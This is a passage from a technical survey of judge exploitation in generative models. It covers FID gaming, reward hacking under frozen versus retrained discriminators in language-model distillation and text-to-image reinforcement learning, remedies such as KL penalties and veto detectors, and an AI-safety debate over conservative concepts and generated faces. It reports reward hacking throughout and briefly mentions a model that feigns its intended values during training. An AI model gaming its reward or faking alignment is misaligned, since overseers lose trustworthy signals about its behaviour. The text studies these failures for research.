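$$\mu\leftarrow\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M\leftarrow\beta M+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad \Sigma_g=M-\mu\mu^{\top},$$

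with $\beta=0.999$. Gradients pass only through the current batch, and training uses no real images beyond their precomputed means and covariances. Starting from a one-step generator with an FID of 3.31, training on single-batch estimates worsened it to 3.84. The moving averages brought it down to 0.81, and a larger generator reached 0.72. Real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the same training images, so by this measure the generators were better than real photographs.

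The researchers also trained the first generator on Fréchet distances from newer networks. To evaluate all the versions more broadly, they proposed a measure called FDr⁶. It divides the generated images' Fréchet distance from the training set by that of real validation images, for each of six networks, and averages the six ratios:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^6=\frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\text{training})}.$$

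Real validation images therefore score exactly 1. CLIP is one of the six networks, but none of these generators trained on it, so the table lists its ratio separately.

| Network used in training | FID | FDr⁶ | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
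| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE together | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception improved the other measures a little, and Yang and colleagues report that the images looked better than the original generator's. But they judged the versions trained on newer networks to have better object structure, although three of these had a worse FID than the original. The SigLIP version had the worst FID of all seven but the second-best CLIP ratio.

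Human votes support part of this. In 2,929 votes by 17 participants, the generators trained on three networks together beat their original versions but lost to real validation photographs, even though the strongest generator had an FID of 0.77. The study did not test a generator trained on Inception alone, so the evidence that it improved is limited to the researchers' own inspection and modest gains in the other measures.

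Inception was a worse guide in a harder task, in which Yang and colleagues trained JiT, a generator that normally needs 50 steps, to produce images in one. Without further training, JiT had a one-step FID of 292. Training on Inception lowered this to 0.77, well below the 50-step original's 2.59. However, the model's FDr⁶ was 12.86, worse than the original's 10.73, and the researchers warn that it may produce artifacts. When they trained on three networks together, FDr⁶ fell to 3.29 and FID was still only 0.85.

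### Why weights and pixels give different results

Chen's images and Yang and colleagues' generators were both optimized to match Inception's means and covariances, but only Chen's images look like noise. The number of adjustable values does not explain this difference. Chen's 512 images contain about 6.3 million pixel values, about three for every mean and covariance to be matched. The generator that Yang and colleagues trained to an FID of 0.81 has far more adjustable values, with 118 million weights.

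A more likely reason is that all of a generator's images depend on the same weights, whereas direct optimization can add a different faint pattern to each image. A generator also receives new random inputs in every batch, so a change to its weights has to lower FID on average over images it has not produced before. Changes that work only for one exact arrangement of pixels tend to cancel out, much as they do when CLIP scores many altered copies of an image.

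The starting point probably matters too. A trained generator can already draw beaks and ears, so producing more of them is an easy way to correct the average features. An optimizer that starts from noise lacks this ability, and can match the features long before it produces anything recognizable. This would explain why the SNGAN developed artifacts when it lost its discriminator early in training, while BigGAN, which had already trained for 100,000 iterations, added plausible body parts. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj also adjusted only BigGAN's first two layers, so the later layers still rendered details as before.

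Training a generator's weights does not prevent this kind of failure. The generator with an Inception Score of 660 also started from a good model, but a much larger learning rate moved it far from that model. None of these experiments changed only the starting point or only the use of shared weights, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

### Replacements for FID

KID also uses Inception's features, but compares the average similarity of pairs within and between the two sets. Its similarity measure for feature lists $u$ and $v$ of length $d$ is

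$$k(u,v)=\Big(\tfrac{1}{d}u^{\top}v+1\Big)^3.$$

Small samples do not inflate the usual estimate of KID, so two sets of real photographs score close to zero even with 512 images each. But because of the power of three, KID compares only averages of products of up to three features. The two-point distribution from the earlier example matches the normal distribution in all these averages, so its KID is also zero. Chen's noise images had a slightly lower KID than real photographs, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that their reweighting gamed KID as thoroughly as FID.

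Replacing Inception with another network changes which errors the measure misses. The reweighting hardly changed the distance computed with CLIP, so CLIP does not share this weakness of Inception, but a reweighting optimized for CLIP might still work. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, each network's own distance improved most when the generator trained on it. Training on ConvNeXt reduced ConvNeXt's ratio to 0.34, so by that measure, too, the generated images were closer to the training set than real validation photographs were.

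A measure that averages several networks is harder to exploit by accident. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FDr⁶ still compares only means and covariances, that its value depends on which networks it includes, and that all six seem to miss some flaws. The measure also becomes less independent of training as more of those networks are used in the training loss. The strongest generators were trained with three of the six, so the CLIP ratio and the human votes are more convincing than the average.

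In *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026) used one network to compute the training reward and others to test the result. They trained a small network to choose the order in which a frozen generator fills in the patches of an image. The small network's reward for each image was the estimated reduction in FID from adding that image to the generated set. As a check, they averaged the FDr⁶ ratios for the five networks other than Inception.

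| Order of patches | Patches removed and regenerated | FID | Average ratio of the five other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 4.09 | 13.69 |
| Random | 32 | 3.80 | 12.82 |
| Learned | 0 | 2.78 | 13.28 |
| Learned | 32 | 2.70 | 12.47 |

Without regeneration, the learned order reduced FID by 32% but the other ratios by only 3%. Its FID was much better than that of a random order with 32 regenerated patches, but it scored worse than the random order when measured with the other networks. Erbach and colleagues note that all the measures improved, and take this as a sign that the gains do not come solely from exploiting the reward. But the small change in the other ratios suggests that much of the reduction in FID was specific to Inception.

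FID remains useful for narrower purposes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider it dependable for detecting failed training and tracking a single run. They also report that when researchers change only minor settings, a lower FID generally means better images. FID is least reliable for comparing models with different architectures or training methods, though researchers often use it this way. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend confirming such comparisons with a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

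## Frozen and retrained judges compared in fine-tuning

Developers also optimize against learned judges when they fine-tune chatbots and text-to-image models. The judge is usually a frozen reward model, but some recent methods keep retraining it, as a GAN does. One experiment with language models compared the two approaches.

### Learning from scores alone

GAN training adjusts the generator using the slope of the discriminator's score with respect to each pixel. A language model's answer has no such slope because it is made of tokens (words or parts of words), which cannot change by small amounts. Reinforcement learning can still train the model because it needs only the scores.

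1. Sample several outputs for the same prompt, for example eight answers to one question.
2. Score each output with the judge.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that outputs with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

If $s(x)$ is the score of an output $x$, and $q_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces it, these steps follow the gradient

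$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}[s(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[s(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains the score but not its slope. Subtracting the average makes the estimate less noisy without changing its direction on average.

In the A, B and C example, the ideal discriminator scored the outputs 0.71, 0.50 and 0.29, and the generator's average score was 0.44. Subtracting that average from each score leaves 0.28 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.15 for C, so A becomes more likely and C less likely, as in a GAN. If the scores are frozen, the generator still does best by producing only A.

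Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

### How a reward model differs from a discriminator

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It corresponds to a GAN's generator, and the reward model corresponds to the discriminator. The match is only partial, as the table shows.

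| | GAN | Fine-tuning on human preferences | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Generator | Policy | Student language model |
| Judge | Discriminator | Reward model | Discriminator |
| What the judge compares outputs with | Real data | Nothing | A stronger model's answers |
| When the judge trains | Throughout | Once, beforehand | Throughout |

A preference reward model learns from pairs of outputs that people have compared, then scores each new output individually. Training against this score therefore has no natural stopping point. An ideal discriminator would give all of a perfect generator's outputs the same score, but a preference model would still score some excellent outputs above others, and the policy would keep shifting towards them.

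Retraining a preference model also takes more human work than retraining a discriminator, because people must vote on the policy's new outputs. A discriminator needs no human labels, since every output of the current generator counts as generated.

### A student trained against a frozen and a retrained discriminator

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using only its written answers. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), treats the small model, or student, as a generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a single score. For each prompt it compares the teacher's answer $y_T$ with a student's answer $y_S$, and minimizes

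$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This has the same form as a relativistic GAN loss. The student then uses GRPO to raise $D(y_S)$.

To find out whether the discriminator has to keep training, Chi and colleagues compared two procedures.

| Stage | Frozen discriminator | Retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The student imitates the teacher's answers for one epoch | The student does the same while the discriminator trains alongside it |
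| Discriminator training | Two epochs on the outputs of the now-frozen student | Continues during reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning | The discriminator's weights stay fixed | Both networks train for two epochs |
| Result | Reward hacking after about 300 steps | No sign of reward hacking |

The student with the frozen discriminator began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average of 329 tokens on the main test set.

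A slight difference in length may have been enough to start the shift toward longer answers. After ordinary imitation, a student with 7 billion parameters wrote answers averaging 320 tokens, a little shorter than the teacher's. A discriminator trained on such answers might learn to score longer ones slightly higher. If frozen, it would still favor longer answers at 1,300 tokens, whereas a retrained discriminator would learn that answers this long come from the student. The experiment does not isolate this cause, but the explanation is consistent with how a GAN's score depends on the current generator.

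The two discriminators also differed in how they were trained. The frozen one trained for two epochs on the outputs of one fixed student, while the other trained on the outputs of a changing student from the start. The frozen one may therefore have become too specialized to guide any other student. A cleaner test would freeze the discriminator partway through a successful joint run and continue training the student, much as the BigGAN experiment did with images.

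Both procedures used a version of GRPO with a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the comparison does not show whether a stronger penalty would have protected the frozen discriminator. Chi and colleagues describe the joint training as stable over thousands of steps. The whole run had about 2,400 steps, of which a third were warm-up and about 1,600 were adversarial training.

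Answers also grew longer under joint training, though by far less. On the main test set, the average answer grew from 345 tokens before distillation to 414 for the student with 7 billion parameters, and from 322 to 439 for the one with 14 billion. Chi and colleagues required answers of acceptable length when choosing which saved version of each student to evaluate, so the published averages may understate the increase.

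The retrained discriminator produced better students. GPT-4o, acting as an independent judge, gave the 7-billion-parameter student 50.8 after GAD, 49.2 after imitation alone and 48.7 before either; the teacher scored 51.7. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. However, human evaluators also preferred the GAD students, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every case.

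Continuing to train the discriminator was not enough by itself. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, the same student scored only 49.0, slightly below imitation. Doubling the discriminator's size lowered a smaller student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Chi and colleagues conclude that the student and discriminator need to be evenly matched.

GAD may also reduce variety. In a toy test with ten possible outputs, the GAD student concentrated on the teacher's outputs that it could easily reach, while the student trained by imitation spread its probability over all of them. Chi and colleagues consider this concentration useful for distillation, but mode collapse also begins this way.

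### What stored answers add

A discriminator that trains only on the student's newest answers may forget the faults of earlier ones, as GAN discriminators can. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested a form of replay in which half of each discriminator batch consisted of stored comparisons between the teacher's answers and older student answers. The total number of comparisons stayed the same, and the student trained only on its newest answers.

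They also worked out what such a discriminator rewards. For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the teacher's probability of answer $y$, $q(y)$ the current student's and $h(y)$ the share of $y$ among the stored student answers. If stored answers make up a fraction $\rho$ of the batch, the ideal score is

$$s^*(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{(1-\rho)\,q(y)+\rho\,h(y)}+c.$$

The constant $c$ depends only on the prompt, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. When $\rho=0$, the score is the log of the density ratio that an ideal GAN discriminator estimates.

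Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student currently does the reverse. Without stored answers, the discriminator scores A 2.77 higher than B. If the stored answers are half A and half B and fill half the batch, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but the student's latest shift affects its scores less.

Old answers can also bias the judge. If the student now matches the teacher but the stored answers still contain 20% A and 80% B, the formula gives A an advantage of 1.39, although the student should no longer change. Ma and colleagues' theory accounts for this and predicts that replay helps only if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds. Their store held 4,096 comparisons from only the last 16 steps, so once the student stopped changing, the stored answers would soon reflect its current behavior.

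They trained two students against GPT-5-Chat's answers and evaluated them on four test sets with three other language models. The table shows average scores. A score of 50 means the evaluator rated the student's answers as highly as the reference answers.

| Student | Evaluator | Imitation only | GAD, newest answers only | GAD, half stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
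| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Replay improved the score in all 24 combinations of student, evaluator and test set. The combinations share prompts and students, so the results are not independent, but their consistency makes a chance result less likely. Under two of the three evaluators, replay raised the Qwen student's average score by more than ordinary GAD had raised it over imitation.

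In one run of 748 adversarial steps, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's newest one. This accuracy fell below 50% at six points without replay and at one point with it. Each discriminator faced a different student, so the accuracy depends on the student as well as the discriminator.

The gains show that it matters which outputs a retrained judge trains on. However, because the store covers only 16 steps, the experiment provides little evidence about faults that the student stopped producing hundreds of steps earlier. It also had no frozen discriminator, so it does not repeat Chi and colleagues' main comparison.

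### Artifacts from frozen image rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the text-to-image model Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps, using several frozen rewards as judges, and recorded how its images changed.

- **Human preference.** HPS, a version of CLIP trained on human choices between images, led to vivid, oversaturated colours and less accurate objects. The quality measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.
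- **Matching the prompt.** An object detector and a language model that checks images against prompts both led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism.
- **Both kinds together.** HPS combined with the object detector gave more stable results, but the colours remained oversaturated.

Under every reward, the images had structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such errors. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, about as often as guessing would. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

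Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that reinforcement learning resists reward hacking better than methods that use the reward's gradient. Their results show that reinforcement learning is still quite vulnerable. An optimizer that samples enough images can find a judge's weaknesses by trial and error.

Over-optimization occurs when training continues to raise the reward after the quality it stands for has stopped improving or begun to fall. The problem has a longer history in language models, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Ban, Hsu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image model, on a preference reward alone (*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, 2026). The reward kept increasing, while image quality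 soon levelled off and then declined.

### Retraining an image reward on reference images

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, applied adversarial training to image rewards. They started with Stable Diffusion 3 and PickScore, another preference model based on CLIP. Whenever the generated images scored higher on average than a set of reference images, the researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking and trained PickScore to separate the two sets, updating only the last two layers of its image network. The reference images came from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, rather than from photographs.

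Mao and colleagues also built a discriminator on DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabeled images. They kept DINOv2 frozen and continued to train a small classifier on its features. In a further experiment, the reward was how accurately a program could read the text in an image. That reward has no weights to retrain, so they added a second frozen reward, the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference image.

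Twelve evaluators compared pairs of images. The table gives the win rates that Mao and colleagues highlight.

| Reward | Retrained? | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Last two layers | Frozen PickScore | 70.0% for image quality |
| PickScore | Last two layers | Original model | 72.6% for aesthetics |
| Text accuracy and CLIP similarity | No | Text accuracy alone | 85.3% for aesthetics |
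| Text accuracy and CLIP similarity | No | Original model | 77.6% for matching the prompt |
| DINOv2 classifier | Classifier only | Frozen DINOv2 similarity | 66.3% for image quality |
| DINOv2 classifier | Classifier only | Original model | 72.4% for aesthetics |

The first pair of models had nearly the same PickScore. The model trained with the retrained version scored 22.78 and the one trained with the frozen version scored 22.82, compared with 21.70 for the original. The evaluators clearly preferred images from the model trained with the retrained version, so two models can reach nearly the same reward with very different results.

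PickScore kept some of its bias after retraining. Fine-tuning with it still increased aesthetic appeal relative to the original model but somewhat reduced image quality. The text reward still slightly reduced aesthetic appeal. Only the DINOv2 classifier improved aesthetic appeal, image quality and agreement with the prompt together.

These results favour retraining, but they do not isolate its effect. Retraining PickScore also introduced reference images, which the frozen version never used. The highest win rate in the table came from an experiment that retrained no judge and used the reference images through a frozen similarity score. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having good examples to compare with. The DINOv2 comparison isolates retraining better because both versions used reference images and the same features, although a similarity score and a classifier use those features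 differently.

### Penalties for leaving the starting model

A common alternative leaves the judge frozen and limits how far the policy can move. If $q_0$ is the starting model, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy produces each output with a probability proportional to $q_0(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}$, so outputs that the starting model rarely produces need a much higher score to become common.

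Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in a million samples, the exploit scores 1, and everything else scores 0. The best policy produces the exploit 2.2% of the time with a penalty weight of $\beta=0.1$, and 99.8% of the time with $\beta=0.05$. The penalty limits an equally rare genuine improvement with the same score just as strongly.

Mao and colleagues found the same sensitivity in practice. With a penalty, training on frozen PickScore raised the score only from 21.70 to 21.84, and text accuracy reached 0.80 instead of 0.91. They also report, based on examples, that the images looked worse. The lower scores alone would not prove that the penalty failed, because a higher score does not mean better images once the score has stopped tracking quality.

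Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, changed how the optimizer uses the scores. They note that GRPO treats the scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 exactly like 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in spread. The smaller differences may be mostly noise from the judge, yet they change the policy just as much.

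Their method replaces this division for each prompt with one for the whole batch, and raises the size of each score's difference from the group average to the power $1+\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, for example, a difference ten times as large has a hundred times the influence. They tested it on FLUX.1 Dev, a 12-billion-parameter image model, using frozen HPS and CLIP rewards.

| Measure | Original model | Ordinary GRPO | Reshaped scores |
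|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (objects, counts and colours) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.2 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

The new method also reached higher HPS and CLIP scores than ordinary GRPO, so some of the damage came from GRPO amplifying small differences, not only from the frozen judges. The new method did not remove all of the damage, since performance on long prompts remained below the original model's. Sun and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too many short prompts.

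### Adding a judge for known faults

Hong and colleagues kept the existing rewards and added another frozen judge, ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. A program refined the question's wording using about 200 labelled images. The resulting judge scored the clean image higher in 80% of the 202 pairs.

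They then trained Janus-Pro with and without it, and GPT-4o rated the images. These are the results for the larger version, with 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.55 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
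| HPS and object detector | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Training with HPS alone made the images less realistic than before, but adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than they were before training. Aesthetic scores fell whenever HPS was used, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. A frozen judge can therefore correct another frozen judge's blind spot once people know what it is. But ArtifactReward must have blind spots too, and longer training might expose them.

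Ban and colleagues first fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev using a frozen preference model combined with checklist questions that a vision-language model answers for each image, such as whether every requested object is present. They then examined 205 failures of the resulting model and found that it repeatedly added garbled text that nobody had requested and drifted towards photographic images when the prompt specified another style.

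They wrote a detector for each problem and trained a second model with the detectors as vetoes. If $z$ is an image's preference score relative to the batch average, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the new score is

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0).$$

If an image is faulty, a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 is unchanged. Passing the detectors adds nothing to an image's score, so the detectors don't become another target to maximize.

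The next table shows the share of comparisons each model won against the original FLUX.2-dev, with Gemini as the evaluator. Ban and colleagues trained Arena's reward model, a preference model, on about 5 million human votes.

| Reward | With Arena's reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and checklists | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, with detectors as vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
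| The same, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the first two checklist models' weights | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The vetoes did not raise the overall win rate, although the second model won more often on clean text and fidelity to the prompt. The two models failed on mostly different prompts, and averaging their weights produced the best model. Ban and colleagues did only one such audit, so they did not test whether new exploits would appear in the next round of training. New exploits did appear when Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly retrained a digit classifier on fooling images.

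People also compared the models in blind tests on Arena's public leaderboard. The final model scored 1,202 and the original scored 1,133, which corresponds to the final model winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The preference model used to train it stayed frozen during reinforcement learning.

### Whether a judge has to keep training

The leaderboard result shows that optimizing against a frozen judge can do some good before any reward hacking sets in, contrary to the strongest claim for retraining. But the optimization was fairly short, at 150 updates per run, and Ban and colleagues kept the best of five saved versions, which limits the harm from over-optimization. They also trained the preference model on a huge number of votes. With only 10,000 votes, the model trained on preference and checklists won 53.7% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% with the full set.

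The case for retraining is stronger when the optimizer runs for a long time and good reference outputs are available. Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator failed within a few hundred steps, while their retrained one worked until the end of the run. Even then, the discriminator needed a warm-up, replay improved it, and the students' answers still grew longer. Retraining also makes outputs resemble the references, including their faults. A student that matched GPT-5-Chat perfectly would reproduce its factual errors, and the discriminator would not penalize them because it could not tell the two models' outputs apart.

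No experiment here compares retraining with the best frozen alternatives under equal conditions. Such a test would use the same reference outputs, starting model and number of updates for every version, tune the penalty on the frozen versions, and have people rate the outputs throughout the run. The evidence so far supports the view that retraining is one of several effective remedies, but not that it works better than a well-trained frozen judge combined with checklists, vetoes and early stopping.

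## The dispute over what generated faces show about AI risk

In 2022, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether realistic generated faces suggest that a network could learn what people value from examples, as other networks have learned what a face looks like. Sceptics argued that a learned concept can be good enough for generating typical examples but still fail when a system searches for whatever scores highest. An older proposal tried to avoid that failure by requiring systems to stay close to typical examples.

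### Concepts that stay close to known examples

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed "conservative concepts" among eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. A conservative concept includes things that resemble known good examples and excludes strange edge cases.

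In one example, an AI system sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might also accept tiny screwdrivers, which could be cheaper to make. But a rule that accepts only the 10,000 originals wouldn't work either, because the system cannot copy any of them exactly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the choice with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept. The rule "all odd numbers" is simple but also accepts −1 and numbers with billions of digits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" accepts nine numbers, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" accepts seven. A list of the four examples accepts no other numbers. A conservative learner would choose one of the two rules in between.

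He also described a system that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. If people add a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin as a bad example, the system may learn to avoid that toxin but still use ricin. With a conservative concept, people would not have to think of every poison, because none of the good burritos contains one. The concept would have to describe the burrito itself, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one in a picture.

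Taylor and colleagues considered training a classifier and then making whatever it accepts most confidently. They expected this to produce edge cases, because the bad examples in the training set rarely include the ones a search would find. Adding such cases to the training set requires labeling strange objects correctly, which people may find hard. The networks of the time also still had other adversarial examples after this kind of training.

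They also considered a GAN and expected a different problem. A system may be much better at detecting differences than at making things precisely. If it lacked the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers, for instance, its discriminator could reject every screwdriver it made. The DCGAN experiments with frozen generators showed a similar imbalance, since new discriminators perfectly separated real images from generated ones that looked good to people.

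### Measuring how unnatural an output is

Jessica Taylor had earlier proposed a way to stay close to good examples without using any bad ones. Her method, in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, first learns a probability distribution $p$ from ordinary burritos. If the system then makes burritos with a distribution $q$, its "bits of unnaturalness" are

$$U=\max_x\,\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

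A value of 10 means that no burrito is more than $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely to come from the system as from the natural distribution. This limits the expected harm. If $c(x)\ge 0$ is the harm that burrito $x$ causes, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[c]=\sum_x q(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;2^{U}\sum_x p(x)\,c(x)=2^{U}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c].$$

Suppose one natural burrito in a billion is dangerous. Then a system with 10 bits of unnaturalness makes a dangerous burrito at most about once in a million attempts, and a system with 20 bits at most about once in a thousand.

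The measure can also be used as a warning before the system makes anything. Suppose a machine can produce only burritos that make up a fraction $f$ of the natural distribution, and the system samples from those. The unnaturalness is then $-\log_2 f$ bits. If the machine could print only burritos that contained dangerous nanomachines, $f$ would be tiny and the unnaturalness very high.

The ratio in Taylor's formula is the inverse of the odds that an ideal discriminator gives to "real". In the A, B and C example, the generator makes C two and a half times as often as it occurs in the data, which gives 1.3 bits. If the generator ever makes the grey smear E, the value is infinite. But a generator that has collapsed onto A scores only 1 bit, because A makes up half of the real data. When applied to one output at a time, Taylor's measure restricts strange outputs but does little to protect variety.

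Ten outputs in a row from the collapsed generator have 10 bits, since the ratios multiply. Taylor considered this growth a serious problem, because a long series of burritos can be very unnatural even if each one is almost ordinary. She also pointed out that any new way of making burritos would produce unusual ones, most of them harmless, so a strict limit could paralyse the system. A loose limit is also risky. If half of all natural burritos happen to have good indirect consequences and half bad, a single bit is enough to select only the bad half.

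The penalty developers use in fine-tuning limits the average of the log-ratio, while Taylor's measure limits its maximum. In the earlier example with a penalty weight of 0.1, an exploit that the starting model produced once in a million samples rose to 2.2% of outputs. The average log-ratio for that policy is about 0.3 bits, but its maximum is 14.4 bits. Taylor's measure is therefore much more sensitive to a rare output that becomes thousands of times more common.

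### Grace's argument from generated faces

The debate about faces and AI risk began long before GANs. Bill Hibbard had proposed building AI systems that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness the systems' goal. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful system might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that a network better than people at recognising expressions would not mistake these for happy people.

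Yudkowsky later argued that human values are fragile. For example, if someone listed everything people value but left out their dislike of boredom, the best future according to that list might repeat one perfect moment forever. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questioned whether this applies to systems that learn from data. Her essay lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Its argument about faces has roughly five premises.

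1. The fragility argument shows what happens when someone removes a whole component of human values. It does not show that a slightly inaccurate version would be disastrous.
2. Faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose is clearly wrong.
3. Networks that learn faces from examples almost never make that kind of mistake.
4. Networks could learn human values about as well as they learn faces, and more data would reduce the remaining error.
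5. Values that are only slightly wrong would still lead to a good future.

For the third premise, Grace showed eight faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, without selecting the best ones. All had noses. She compared an adult who leaves boredom out of a list of human values to a child who leaves the nose out of a face drawn from memory. She suggested that deep learning avoids both mistakes because it does not depend on anyone remembering what to include. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo on the site, but guessed that developers could make such failures rare.

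Grace supported the fifth premise by pointing out that people's values already differ. Even one person might reach different conclusions after long reflection, depending on how it went. Leaving the future to an AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse than leaving it to other people. She also said that she could not describe a set of values that was close enough to human ones to result from good training but would still be catastrophic.

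She made an exception for a system that comes to understand it is in training and only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could be almost anything, so the comparison with faces would not help.

The third premise is empirical, and it is largely true of what people can see in a single face but less true of other properties. A generator can leave out whole kinds of face while each face it makes looks fine, and by one estimate StyleGAN2 covered only 43% of real faces. Most images from the original StyleGAN contained a droplet-shaped artifact until researchers changed its architecture. Eight samples also provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if 31% of a generator's faces were bad, all eight would be good about 5% of the time.

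Rare failures matter little for pictures, because people can discard a bad face and improve the generator, but they would matter a great deal for a system that could cause irreversible harm with a single bad decision. The fourth premise is also empirical, but nobody has tested it for values the way researchers have tested image generators for faces.

### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on Twitter that he would be impressed when the image a system considers the most face-like possible looked human. When asked what he meant, he said that AI systems can certainly learn what a face is, but asking them for the most face-like thing does not produce a very human face. He called this one of many objections. Another was whether anyone could make a system pursue the human concept at all.

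Several people answered that generators such as StyleGAN turn random numbers into faces that resemble their training data, and do not search for the face with the highest score. One of them gave a version of StyleGAN2 an input of all zeros, the most probable input under a Gaussian distribution, and got an ordinary face. That result concerns the generator, but Soares's challenge is about the function that judges the faces.

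It is easy to confuse drawing a sample from a distribution, choosing the most probable output, and choosing the output with the highest score. Even choosing the most probable output can give an untypical result. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a sample will almost never be all heads and will usually contain about 60. The discussion under *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes the same effect for burritos, where the most probable single arrangement of atoms would be small, cold and crystalline.

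A system can also combine sampling with search, for example by drawing $N$ samples and keeping the one that a judge scores highest. The probability that it outputs a particular $x$ is at most $N\,q(x)$, where $q$ is the generator's distribution, because $x$ must be among the samples. Relative to $q$, this procedure therefore has at most $\log_2 N$ bits of unnaturalness in Taylor's sense.

If one output in a million exploits the judge and gets the top score, the outcome depends on how hard the system searches.

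| Procedure | Chance of producing the exploit | Limit on unnaturalness |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.0001% | 0 bits |
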